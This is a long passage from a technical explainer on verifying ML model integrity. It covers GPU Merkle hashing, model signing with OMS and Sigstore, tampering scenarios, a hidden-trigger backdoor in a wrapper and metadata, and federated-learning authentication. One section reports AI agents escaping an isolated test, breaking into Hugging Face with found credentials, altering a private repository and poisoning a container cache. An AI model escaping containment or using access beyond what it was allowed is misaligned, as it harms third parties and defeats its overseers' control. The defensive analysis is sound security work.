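If someone alters block 3, then h₃, h₃₄ and the root change, while h₁, h₂, h₄ and h₁₂ stay the same. Two people who have kept all the intermediate values can therefore locate the change by comparing their roots, then h₁₂ and h₃₄, and then h₃ and h₄. The number of steps grows slowly with the size of the model. GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up 8,623 MB in Gan and Ghodsi's tests. That is about a million blocks of 8,192 bytes, and finding an altered one takes about 20 steps. Updating the root after one block changes takes about as many steps and doesn't require a new pass through the whole model.

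A file's Merkle root differs from its ordinary SHA-256 hash, even if the tree uses SHA-256 at every step, so a recipient can't check the root against the SHA-256 value on a hub's page. The root also depends on the block size and on how the program pads an incomplete block, so both sides have to use the same settings to get matching roots.

### Hashing on graphics cards

Gan and Ghodsi report that a processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, depending on the hash function, and 34 seconds to save it to a file. The hashing time matters little for a single download, because the model would take over a minute to arrive on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a download program can hash the data as it arrives, as PyTorch's does. It matters more to an organisation that wants to check a model every time it loads it, in case an employee or intruder has altered the stored copy.

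Sentry, the system Gan and Ghodsi built, calculates the hash on the graphics card that will run the model. Graphics cards can do thousands of calculations at once, which suits a Merkle tree. PyTorch scatters a model's layers across the card's memory, so Sentry can either copy them into one continuous block before hashing or hash them where they are. For GPT2-XL, copying needs another 8,623 MB of memory, compared with 54 MB for hashing in place.

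The best-known result, a speed-up of 269 times, applies to one combination of model, hash function and graphics card.

| Hash function | Speed-up | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SHA3 | 269 times | GPT2-XL, hashed in place on an Nvidia RTX A6000 |
| SHA-256 | 1.1 to 30 times | Six models and all of Sentry's methods, on the same card |
| SHA-256 | 52.4 times | GPT2-XL, hashed in place on an Nvidia A100 |

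SHA3, a newer standard than SHA-256, has a larger speed-up mainly because the processor computes it slowly, whereas modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. If the 26 seconds also refers to SHA3, the graphics card took about a tenth of a second.

The comparison also favours the graphics card because the processor calculated one ordinary hash from start to finish, while the graphics card used a Merkle tree. The processor had 64 cores and could have divided the blocks of a Merkle tree among them, so part of the speed-up probably comes from the tree rather than the graphics card.

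Sentry hashes a model's tensors after the program has loaded them, instead of hashing the file. The result therefore doesn't depend on the file format, as long as the tensors keep their order and number type. But the hash doesn't cover the tokenizer or the chat template, and if the model came as an unrestricted pickle file, any harmful code in it would have run before the check.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a second design, from Intel. It also uses Merkle trees, and it can check models too large for the graphics card's memory by loading and hashing one piece at a time. Spoczynski and Melara say it cuts the checking time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they give no specific model, graphics card or measured time for this claim, so it can't be compared with Sentry's results.

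The paper's figures for processors are also inconsistent. It estimates that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. At that speed, a 100 GB model would take 36 to 72 seconds, but elsewhere the paper gives several minutes. Its estimate of "seconds" for a graphics card is plausible, though moving 100 GB from the processor to the card would alone take about three seconds at the paper's stated link speed of 32 GB per second.

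Spoczynski and Melara's main security argument is that if the processor checks a model and then passes it to the graphics card, an attacker with access to the machine could alter it in between. They want to both check and use the model on the graphics card, inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't change. This protection depends on Intel hardware features that they describe as still to come.

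The example code in their paper contains the same kind of gap. It reads the model file once to hash it and again to load it, so someone who can write to the storage could swap the file between reads. A program can avoid this by reading the file into memory once, then hashing and loading that copy. The code also marks the model as verified without comparing the hash with any reference value, unless the user supplies keys for checking a signature.

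## Signing model files

The sender can digitally sign the reference hashes and store them next to the model, so the recipient doesn't need to get them from a separate trusted source. The recipient only has to know beforehand who should have signed.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing whole models. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry-backed group, released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025 and formalised the OMS file format in June. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the format works with models of any type and size.

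### From a folder of files to one signature

Signing each file separately isn't enough, because people can mix files from different releases, as Red Hat points out. An attacker could put last year's tokenizer next to this year's weights. Every signature would be valid, but the model would misread its input. OMS therefore signs one list that covers the whole folder:

1. The signing program hashes every file, using SHA-256 or a similar function. It can hash several files at once and split very large ones into parts.
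2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.
3. It puts the manifest into a fixed layout, so that the same list always produces the same bytes, and signs it with a private key.
4. It wraps the manifest and signature together and adds what the recipient needs for the check, such as a certificate.
5. It saves the result as a separate file, called `model.sig` by default, and leaves the model's own files unchanged.
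6. The recipient's program checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of each file on its own disk and compares the two sets of hashes. The model passes only if all of them match.

The separate hashes also help when a hub offers the same model in several formats. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that a user who needs only the safetensors version can check just those files.

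### Three ways to establish who signed

With a bare key pair, the publisher gives recipients the public key by a route they trust, as the colleague who emailed the classifier did in person. This needs no outside organisation and works without an internet connection. But every recipient must store the right key, and the publisher must protect the private key for as long as anyone relies on it.

A certificate chain reduces the number of keys that recipients store. An authority signs the publisher's certificate, and another authority may sign the first one's certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that the recipient already trusts. A company can run its own root and issue a certificate to each team. The recipient then needs only the root certificate to check signatures from teams it has never dealt with, though the publisher still has to protect a private key.

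Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. The developer, or an automated training job, logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub, which issues a token identifying them. The signing program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, which returns a certificate that ties the key to the login and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The program signs the manifest, records the signature and certificate in a public log and discards the private key.

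The certificate soon expires, but the log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, so recipients can still check the model years later. The log also makes signatures public, so the company can notice if a rogue insider releases a model in its name, but only if someone there watches the log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says that the log prevents such releases, which is too strong, because the log doesn't block anyone from signing.

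| Method | What the recipient needs beforehand | What an attacker needs to sign as the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | The publisher's public key | The private key |
| Certificate chain | The root certificate and the publisher's name | The private key, or a false certificate from an authority under that root |
| Sigstore | The publisher's login name and identity provider, and Sigstore's own public keys | Control of the publisher's login account |

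### Why the check must name the expected signer

Anyone can sign a model, so an attacker who replaces a model on shared storage can log in to Sigstore with their own account and sign the replacement. The replacement then has a valid signature, a genuine certificate and a log entry, and a program that checks only for a valid signature will accept it.

The recipient has to check whether a particular person or organisation signed the file. Sigstore's verification command therefore also takes the signer's identity, such as an email address, and the identity provider that confirmed it. The provider matters because the same name can belong to different people at different providers.

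Recipients also need to get the signer's expected identity from a source the attacker can't edit. If Huynh and Hardouin had signed PoisonGPT under its misspelt publisher name, "EleuterAI", the check would have passed for a recipient who copied the signer's identity from the model's page.

Whether a model is signed with a certificate or a bare key, the recipient may accept an attacker's signature. Maruseac and colleagues give an example command for certificates that specifies a trusted root certificate but no signer. If that root belongs to a public authority with thousands of customers, the attacker may be one of them and hold a genuine certificate in their own name. A team can avoid this by using a root that certifies only its own release staff, or by also checking the name in the certificate. With a bare key, the recipient must use the copy of the public key they already have, because an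 attacker who replaces the signature file can put their own public key in it.

CoSAI recommends checking the signer against a written policy before checking the files. The policy can include rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on pickle files.

### A hand-off between two teams

Suppose a research team has trained a language model to sort customer complaints, and a deployment team will run it. Months earlier, the two teams agreed that releases would come from the account `release@lab.example`, logged in through the company's identity provider. The deployment team wrote the account name and the identity provider into the script that loads models.

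The research team removes leftover working files from the folder, signs it and uploads the folder and `model.sig` to shared storage. An attacker with write access to the storage then adds a line to the chat template. When the deployment team's script downloads the folder, it finds a valid signature from the right account and compares the hashes:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
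|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| `config.json` | 04ab… | 04ab… |
| `tokenizer.json` | e95d… | e95d… |
| `chat_template.jinja` | 31f0… | b882… |

The last row differs, so the script stops before it loads anything. Red Hat showed the same result with Granite 3.2, an IBM language model with two billion weights. The signed model passed the check, but after the tester deleted the model's configuration file, the check failed with the message "Signature mismatch".

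The attacker could try something else:

| Attacker's next attempt | What the script finds |
|---|---|
| Change the template's hash in the manifest | The signature no longer matches the manifest |
| Sign the altered folder from their own account | A valid signature from the wrong signer |
| Delete `model.sig` | No signature |
| Restore an older release together with its signature | A valid signature from the right signer |
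| Add a new file and leave the others alone | A valid signature and matching hashes for every listed file |

The first two attempts fail, but the third can succeed if the team's script loads unsigned models with a warning, because the attacker then only has to delete the signature file. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* argues that a strict check must refuse to load the model after any error, including a missing signature or a crash in the checking program. It describes a warning-only mode as a temporary step for organisations that still have unsigned models, and says this mode gives no protection against tampering.

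CoSAI advises checking a model's signature at download and again just before loading the model into memory, in case someone has altered the copy on disk.

### Stolen keys and revocation

If a thief copies a publisher's private key, the publisher has to revoke it, which means getting recipients to stop accepting it.

If someone steals the signing key and recipients have only a bare public key to check signatures against, the publisher has to send every recipient a new one by a route the thief doesn't control. If the publisher uses a certificate instead, the authority that issued it can add it to a published list of revoked certificates. The list protects only recipients whose software checks it, and an interceptor may be able to block the request for it.

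When a publisher revokes a stolen key, recipients also have to decide whether to accept models signed before the theft. Suppose a thief copies the key on 10 March and the publisher finds out on 20 March. A model signed on 5 March is genuine, but one signed on 15 March may not be. If an independent service recorded the time of each signature, recipients can keep accepting models signed before 10 March. If the signer supplied the only date, the thief can backdate a signature to 5 March. Recipients then have to reject every signature made with that key, and the publisher has to sign all its models again.

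Sigstore leaves much less to steal because each private key exists only briefly. An attacker who takes over the publisher's login account can still sign models until the publisher regains control. Those signatures remain valid afterwards, and revoking the expired certificate wouldn't help because recipients accept expired certificates by design. But the publisher can search the public log for signatures it didn't make and tell recipients which models to reject.

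Permission to upload a model also shouldn't give access to its signing key. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite leaked Hugging Face tokens. A thief with one of these could upload an altered model but couldn't sign it as the publisher, unless the token also gave access to the signing key or login. Sigstore suggests that hubs could sign unsigned models at upload. This would protect a model from tampering after upload, but the hub would also sign whatever a thief uploaded with a stolen token.

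Signing a model does not reveal tampering that happened before it was signed. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signing as early as possible. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building a software update, and the company then signed the update.

### Older versions and added files

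In the fourth attempt in the hand-off, the attacker tries to restore an older signed release. Security engineers call this a rollback. It helps the attacker if, say, version 1.2 has a known backdoor or a faulty template that version 1.3 fixed.

An attacker who controls the storage can also substitute a different current model from the same publisher. If the research team signs both its complaint sorter and a spam filter from the same account, the spam filter passes the check for the complaint sorter. *Cold-Start Model Delivery* therefore proposes that the recipient's policy name the model and, where possible, the version, as well as the signer. This requires the publisher to put the name and version inside the signed manifest, because the attacker could change them in a file name or on a web page.

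A recipient who knows exactly which release they want can also pin the hash of its signed manifest. Verification will then reject any other release, no matter who signed it. As with pinned commits on a hub, someone has to update the hash for every new version. A recipient who always wants the newest version is harder to protect, because an attacker can keep presenting an old version as the newest. The study lists this as an open question.

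The fifth attempt, adding a file, works against a program that checks only the files listed in the manifest. Suppose the loading software uses an optional file of custom code if one is present. The research team's release had no such file, so the manifest doesn't list one. When the attacker adds one, every listed file still matches, so the check passes.

The recipient's program should therefore also check that every file in the folder appears in the manifest, or copy only the listed files into an empty folder and load the model from there. The check sometimes rejects a harmless folder, for example when a download tool has left its own records there. In its demonstration, Red Hat deleted Git's hidden folder before signing the model.

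### Signing the weights but not the templates

People often add or edit templates after the publisher has signed the other model files. When this makes a signature check fail, it is tempting to leave templates out of the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested what an attacker can do if they are left out.

The attacker takes a genuine model and leaves its weights alone, but uploads it again with two altered text files. One is a wrapper, a small program that builds the prompt and formats the model's answer. The other is a metadata file with settings for the wrapper. Each time the model answers, the wrapper evaluates two conditions:

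HMAC_k(marker) = a

SHA-256(N(W)) = h

The marker is an innocent-looking piece of text hidden in the wrapper, and HMAC_k uses the attacker's secret key k to compute a message authentication code from it. W is the text of the wrapper, and N removes comments and extra spaces so that reformatting doesn't affect the check. The metadata file holds the two expected values, a and h. If both conditions are true, the wrapper changes the model's answer; otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged.

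Splitting the trigger between two files makes it hard to find. Someone who reads the metadata sees two strings of random-looking characters, and a scanner that searches the wrapper for a readable trigger finds none.

The researchers tested this on 15 language and vision-language models, using harmless changes such as a visible banner in the answer. For five recent models, they measured how often the change was still visible after various defences were applied.

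| Defence | Share of answers with the attacker's change |
|---|---|
| None | 91–100% |
| Scanning the metadata | 73–80% |
| Scanning the wrapper | 71–78% |
| PromptShield, which filters suspicious text | 68–76% |
| Signatures that leave out the wrapper and metadata | 75–82% |

Partial signing left the attack open because the check covered only files that the attacker hadn't touched. The apparent reduction from 91–100% is puzzling, since checking the signature on unaltered weights doesn't change the model's answers. The paper attributes rates below 100% to differences in how answers are formatted, read and filtered, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the effect of signing.

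Testing the model wouldn't have revealed the change either. On SST-2, which tests how well a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy was 91.3% with the clean wrapper and 90.8% with the altered one.

According to the paper, the attack is "blocked by construction" if the publisher signs the whole release, including the wrapper and metadata. No experiment tests this claim, but the argument for it is sound. The attack needs an altered wrapper, which would no longer match its hash in the manifest. The recipient must still insist on the original publisher's signature, because the attacker could sign the entire altered release under another name.

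This attack is less practical than some simpler ones because the attacker needs some way to put the secret key k on the machine that runs the model. Mir2k's harmful chat templates on Hugging Face needed no such key. Signing the templates protects against both kinds of tampering after release.

### The case for signing, and its adoption

In a position paper at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that people who download open models face significant supply-chain risks, some of which attackers have already exploited. An attacker might replace a model with malware, or a publisher might train one with a vulnerable software library or on poisoned or restricted data. The paper proposes that publishers use Sigstore to sign their models and to prove facts about the data they used. Mihai Maruseac, one of the paper's authors, also leads the OpenSSF signing project.

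Signatures let recipients detect a replaced model, but a model trained on poisoned data still has a valid signature because nobody altered it after signing. A signed statement about the training data would let recipients reject models trained on a data set later found to be poisoned. If the publisher lies in that statement, the signature only proves who made it. CoSAI accepts this limitation and expects recipients to stop trusting publishers who make false claims.

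Nvidia, the clearest example of adoption, has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. CoSAI describes NGC as the first major model hub to do so. Nvidia staff helped design OMS and edit CoSAI's guidance. One of Red Hat's security products includes a tool that checks OMS signatures. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) states that users of hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face had no indication at the time that an uploaded model matched what its creators intended.

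A signature helps only if somebody checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery* explains why serving systems still leave that check to be done manually. The study examined KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. Kubernetes can refuse to start a program unless its container image (a package with the program and everything it needs) has an approved signature. But KServe usually downloads the model separately, after this check. Nothing compares the downloaded files with a hash or signature, so an altered model still starts.

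The study compared four ways of delivering a model. In two, Kubernetes itself fetches the model as a container image, so the existing checks could cover it, though today's tools need extra configuration for one of them. In the other two, KServe's own download program fetches the files, and only a check inside that program could catch an altered model. One of these is the common method of downloading from cloud storage or a hub.

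Georgii Kliukovkin, who wrote the study, has proposed adding such a check to KServe's download program. The proposal was still under review when the study appeared in 2026. Speed needn't be an obstacle, since hashing a 140 GB model during the download added less than 0.1% to the time. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards increased the total time from 37 to 57 minutes. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to check the signature itself, but that time doesn't grow with the size of the model.

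Red Hat's tool already checks signatures on Kubernetes, but only for programs that an administrator has marked, and it examines files after they arrive. The study comes from a contributor to the one platform it covers, so it can't show how many organisations check signatures in other ways. A strict check also lets an attacker stop a model from starting by damaging its files, though Kliukovkin considers a failed start better than running an altered model.

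### What the Hugging Face breach changed and left intact

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but the agents got out and searched Hugging Face for solutions to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

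The agents also had ways to alter what Hugging Face distributes. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public data set and confirmed that the accounts had write access. The agents later obtained permission to write to some of the company's source code as well. The published accounts describe what they changed:

| Target | Outcome |
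|---|---|
| Public models, data sets and apps | Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering |
| Hugging Face's published software packages and container images | They matched their expected hashes |
| One private source code repository | The agents modified it, but nobody merged or released the change |
| An internal database | The agents read it, and Hugging Face found no sign that they wrote to it |
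| Data sets used by the agents | The agents uploaded files of their own, including attack code and stolen data |

The accounts differ on whether the source code was changed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's later report, says that a review found no unauthorised commits or branches. OpenAI says that its agents modified a private repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, and that the branch was then deleted. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says more narrowly that the review found no unauthorised change that reached users, which is consistent with both accounts.

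No account reports an altered model, but the evidence that users' models were intact is weaker than the evidence that Hugging Face's own software was. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it verified that its packages and container images were clean, but for users' public models it says only that it found no evidence of tampering. Users who wanted to know whether a particular model was intact had to rely on the company's investigation of its own compromised systems.

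A checksum from the hub can't show users whether a model file has been tampered with, because a file uploaded with stolen user credentials would receive a new, matching checksum. If the publisher signs the file outside the hub, users can check their copy without relying on the hub's records. Intruders on the hub can still delete the signature or restore an older release, but they can't sign a new release.

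Signing doesn't protect model files if the publisher keeps the signing key on the compromised system. noze reports that the agents found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens and used it to make valid tokens. That key didn't sign models, but a model-signing key stored in the same place would have been just as exposed.

The same agents also carried out a replacement inside OpenAI that was much closer to a man-in-the-middle attack. OpenAI's test machines fetched software through an internal cache, which kept copies of files from outside. OpenAI found that the agents had caused the cache to store their own container image under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted image could have received and run the agents' version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A cache that stores models could be attacked in the same way. A check that required the real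 publisher's signature would have rejected the agents' image.

### Official and industry guidance

Government agencies recommend signatures in general terms. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to use digital signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of each part of an AI system. NIST's 2024 guidance on secure development of generative AI recommends that developers supply hashes or signatures for a model and its components, artifacts and documentation. That wording covers templates and configuration files, so signing only the weights would not be enough. Both documents predate version 1.0 of the OMS tool.

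CoSAI's guidance is more specific, though it comes from companies that build and sell AI and security products. CoSAI recommends OMS by name and says publishers should sign a model no later than when they store it in a hub. Anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise changes the model should sign it again. Hubs should check signatures between upload and download, and may reject models with invalid signatures or with files missing from the manifest.

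CoSAI also claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. This is true for recipients who check every file against the right signer and refuse unsigned models. Even then, a hub can withhold a new release and keep serving an old one.

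## Authenticating participants and updates in federated learning

A publisher can sign a finished model once, but a federated project sends models and updates back and forth in every round. The server has to verify that updates come from its participants, and the participants have to verify that the global model comes from the server. Both sides therefore need each other's keys, or a certificate authority they both trust, before the first round. Setting this up is called enrolment or provisioning.

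### How a participant joins

A participant needs to be able to recognise the server and prove its own identity. The project's organisers often run their own certificate authority for this. Each participant stores the authority's root certificate, which it uses to check the server's certificate. It also has its own private key and a certificate from the same authority.

NVIDIA's *Distributed Provisioning* describes enrolment for its framework, FLARE. For a hospital, the steps are:

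1. The project administrator creates the certificate authority and records the server's address.
2. The hospital's administrator runs a command that creates a private key and a certificate request, which contains the hospital's name and the matching public key.
3. The hospital sends the request to the project administrator and keeps the private key on its own machine.
4. The project administrator approves the request and returns a signed package with the hospital's certificate, the root certificate and the server's address.
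5. The project administrator sends the root certificate's fingerprint (its SHA-256 hash) by a separate trusted route, such as a phone call.
6. The hospital's software computes the fingerprint of the root certificate in the package and compares the two. If they match, it builds the folder of credentials and settings that the hospital needs to take part, called a startup kit.

The hospital can skip the comparison by leaving the fingerprint out of the command. The software still checks the package's signatures and whether the certificate matches the hospital's private key. But it checks the signatures against the root certificate in the same package.

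### What an interceptor can do during enrolment

An attacker who controls the email account that the hospital uses for these files can set up their own certificate authority, use it to certify the hospital's key, and put their own server's address in the package. If the hospital doesn't check the fingerprint, every other check passes, because all the signatures lead back to the attacker's root certificate. The hospital then makes valid, encrypted connections to the attacker's server.

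To forward updates to the real server, the attacker also needs a certificate that the real project accepts. They can get one in step 3 by replacing the hospital's request with one that contains the hospital's name and the attacker's public key. If the project administrator approves it, the attacker can pose as the hospital to the server and as the server to the hospital. Mutual TLS works normally on both connections, and the attacker can read and alter everything the hospital and server send each other until someone replaces the certificates.

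The fingerprint protects the hospital from a false root certificate, but the project administrator can't use it to check whose request they are approving. OpenFL, another open-source framework, includes that check in the manual procedure in its *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)*. The participant's software displays a hash of the certificate request. The person who will sign the request phones the participant, asks them to read out the hash, and signs only if it matches. OpenFL calls this phone call the root of trust.

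A careful project needs to check both the root certificate and the participant's request. In NVIDIA's procedure, the project administrator sends only the root fingerprint separately, so a project using FLARE should add a call to verify the request. OpenFL's participants need a safe way to get the root certificate. OpenFL's *Digital Certificates and PKI Requirements* warns that trust in this certificate depends on how securely the organisers distribute it and protect its private key.

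Organisers can also create the keys themselves, which is simpler for participants but means that private keys have to be sent to them. An older version of FLARE's documentation describes NVIDIA's password-protected startup kits, which contain the root certificate, the participant's certificate and its private key. Anyone who intercepts a kit and its password can pose as that participant, so the password shouldn't be in the same email as the kit. The certificate authority signs each file in a kit, but an interceptor who replaces the whole kit can include a different root certificate and matching signatures.

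OpenFL's semi-automatic procedure uses a token instead. The organisers create a token that is valid for 24 hours and send it to the participant along with the root certificate. The participant's machine uses the token to request a certificate, which is valid for a year. Anyone who reads the token in transit could request a certificate in the participant's name, so the token has to stay secret, unlike a fingerprint, which only has to arrive unaltered.

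### Default settings in Flower, FLARE and OpenFL

All three frameworks encrypt connections by default, but they differ in how participants prove who they are.

| | Flower | FLARE | OpenFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default connection | TLS | Mutual TLS | TLS, with a certificate for every machine |
| Setting that turns encryption off | `--insecure` | `clear` | `disable_tls` |
| Participant's proof of identity | A signed timestamp | A certificate, then a token in every message | A certificate |
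| Delivery of credentials | Organisers distribute the root certificate and register participants' public keys | A startup kit, or a signed package and a fingerprint | A request confirmed by phone, or a 24-hour token |

Flower, an open-source framework that many researchers use, recommends TLS for every connection between participants and the server, and supports unencrypted connections for local testing. However, its basic deployment guide uses the `--insecure` option, and Flower's *Enable TLS connections* explains how to replace it. A team that copies only the basic guide's commands will send its updates unencrypted.

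With TLS on, a Flower participant checks the server's certificate. It identifies itself by signing the current time with its private key rather than presenting its own certificate, and the server checks this signature in each request. According to Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes*, the server accepts any participant by default. The signature then prevents one participant from posing as another, but it doesn't stop a stranger from joining and sending harmful updates. If the organisers turn on a stricter mode, the server accepts only participants whose public keys they have registered.

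Flower supplies a script that generates keys for a whole project but advises using it only for prototypes. The script puts every participant's private key in one folder, so anyone who can read that folder can impersonate any participant.

NVIDIA's *Communication Security* explains that FLARE uses mutual TLS by default. But the sample settings in NVIDIA's enrolment guide select one-way TLS, in which only the server presents a certificate, so a project that copies them gets a weaker connection than the default. OpenFL lets users turn TLS off if they trust the connection and the machines.

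### Where a proxy can still alter an update

TLS protects an update only as far as the machine at the other end of the connection, which may be a proxy rather than the server. Many organisations route traffic through proxies, and FLARE supports this. In one of NVIDIA's examples, participants use one-way TLS to connect to a proxy, which forwards their messages to the server unencrypted.

FLARE's server can't identify participants by their TLS certificates in this arrangement, because it sees only the proxy's connection. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.private.fed.authenticator* (2025) shows how the two sides log in instead:

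1. The participant sends the server a random number.
2. The server signs this number together with its own name, and sends back the signature, its certificate and a second random number.
3. The participant checks the signature, and checks that the name is the one it expects.
4. The participant signs the second number together with its own name, and sends the signature and its certificate.
5. The server checks them and issues a token, along with a signature on the participant's name and the token.

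An attacker can't replay an old login because the random numbers change each time. After login, every message carries the participant's name, the token and the token's signature, and the server checks all three. None of these signatures covers the update itself.

Suppose someone has broken into the proxy and changes one weight in a hospital's update:

| Part of the message | Sent by the hospital | Received by the server |
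|---|---|---|
| Name | hospital-a | hospital-a |
| Token and its signature | Valid | Valid |
| First weight in the update | 0.50 | 3.5 |

The server accepts the message. The attacker could also copy the name and token onto their own update. A proxy that decrypts Flower's traffic could make a similar substitution, because a participant's signature covers a timestamp but not the update. NVIDIA requires messages to be protected from being read or changed along the whole route, so whoever sets up the proxy has to secure both the proxy and the network behind it.

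The organisers can avoid the problem by running mutual TLS directly between participant and server. A proxy can then forward the encrypted data but can't decrypt it, because it has neither side's private key. If the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, the participant can sign the update before sending it, and the server can check the signature with the participant's registered key. The signature stays with the update, as it does with a signed model file on shared storage. If the proxy changes the 0.50 to 3.5, the signature no longer matches.

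Signatures also work with secure aggregation because a participant can sign its masked update. The server can then detect changes to the masked values without learning the original update, which hash-bound masks alone don't allow.

Another option is to encrypt each message end to end, inside the TLS connection. NVIDIA's *CellNet Architecture* lists this as a feature of FLARE, and syft_flwr's *privacy model* describes an extension of Flower that does it by default. This hides the update from the proxy, but the recipient can't be sure who sent it unless the encryption also authenticates the sender.

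### PQ-FLCom's three levels of protection

Castiglione, Loia and colleagues, in *PQ-FLCom* (2026), added signatures and encryption to the federated learning framework Flower and tested what happens to a model with and without them. They used ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM to let two machines agree on a secret key. Both are NIST standards designed to resist quantum computers, which could eventually break the signatures and key exchanges that most systems use today.

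| Level | What the participant does with its update | What an interceptor can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends it unprotected | Read it and alter it |
| 1 | Hashes it with SHA3-512 and signs the hash with ML-DSA-87 | Read it, but not alter it unnoticed |
| 2 | Also encrypts it with AES-256-GCM, using a key agreed through ML-KEM-512 | Neither read it nor alter it unnoticed |

At levels 1 and 2, the server checks the signature on each update and leaves out any update that fails. Castiglione and colleagues suggest level 1 for uses such as diagnosing faults in remote equipment, where the updates reveal little, and level 2 for medical devices and sensitive production data.

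Resistance to quantum computers matters more for the encryption than for the signatures. An attacker can record encrypted updates now and decrypt them years later, when the patients' data may still be sensitive. Forging a signature years later wouldn't help, because that round of training would already be over. PQ-FLCom nevertheless combines a high-security version of ML-DSA with the smallest standard version of ML-KEM, which has a lower security rating.

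### How much altered updates reduced accuracy

The first experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photos in ten classes, and ResNet18, an image classifier already trained on other photos. Castiglione and colleagues divided the photos evenly among ten simulated participants. In each of 30 rounds, the server chose five participants, and each trained the model once on its own photos. The simulated interceptor added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to every weight in the updates it altered.

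| Updates altered | Average accuracy over 30 rounds | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 79.5% | 94.1% |
| 30% | 60.6% | 47.4% | 78.4% |
| All | 27.3% | 18.3% | 32.2% |

With 30% of updates altered, the model started at about 78% and soon got worse, even though most updates were genuine. Averaging cancels some of the noise but not enough. If k of m updates contain independent noise, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of

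0.1 · √k / m

This gives about 0.045 when all five updates are noisy and 0.02 when only one is. Many of ResNet18's weights are no larger than a few hundredths, so even one noisy update can obscure much of what the model has learned.

These results are all from level 0. They measure the harm that an interceptor can do to unprotected updates, and don't test the signatures.

The second experiment was harder, using Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 photos of 200 kinds of object, and a larger classifier, ResNet50. Some participants had many photos of one kind and few of another. Castiglione and colleagues ran it with 50, 75 and 100 participants, found similar behaviour at all three sizes, and published detailed noise results for the run with 75.

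They also tried a more damaging attack called sign-flipping, which replaces a participant's weights θ with −5θ. If 30% of participants appear to return −5θ and the rest return θ, the average is

0.7θ + 0.3 · (−5θ) = −0.8θ

Almost every weight in the global model then has the wrong sign.

| Attack | Protection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | About 75% |
| Noise in 30% of updates | None | 16% on average |
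| Noise in all updates | None | 0.77% on average |
| Sign-flipping in 30% of updates | None | 0.31% after 100 rounds |
| Sign-flipping in 30% of updates | Signatures (level 1) | 74.65% after 100 rounds |

Random guessing among 200 classes gives 0.5% accuracy, so sign-flipping left the unprotected model useless. Castiglione and colleagues describe the 75% accuracy without an attack as an average over 200 rounds, but they also say the model needed all 200 to reach a satisfactory level, so 75% is probably closer to the final accuracy.

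The last row is the only test of the defence against an attack. The server rejected every altered update because the interceptor changed the updates after participants had signed them and had no keys to re-sign them. Any sound signature method would have rejected them too. The more informative finding is that the model still reached about 75% after the server discarded roughly 30% of the updates. If the interceptor had altered all of them, the server would have had no updates to average.

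Castiglione and colleagues didn't try to reconstruct training data from intercepted updates, so the case for level 2 rests on the known strength of the encryption.

### What the signatures cost

The signatures add little to the amount of data sent. Castiglione and colleagues estimate the extra bytes per round as

(N + 1) × signature size

where N is the number of participants and the 1 stands for the server's signature on the global model. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes. With 50 participants, the total is 51 × 4,627 = 235,977 bytes, or about 0.24 MB, which takes about 0.2 seconds to send at 10 megabits per second. At 44 MB each, 50 ResNet18 updates come to 2.2 GB, more than 9,000 times as much.

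The formula omits each participant's 2,592-byte public key, which adds 0.13 MB in total, and counts the server's signature only once, though it must be sent to all 50 participants. With both corrections, the total is about 0.59 MB, still negligible compared with the size of ResNet18. This overhead would matter more for phones whose updates are only a few kilobytes, because the signature alone could double the size of an update.

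Processing time is a bigger concern. Castiglione and colleagues timed each step at level 2 with ResNet18 and a single participant:

| Step | Machine | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the update | Participant | 0.09 seconds |
| Encrypting it | Participant | 0.10 seconds |
| Decrypting it | Server | 0.64 seconds |
| Checking the signature | Server | 4.79 seconds |

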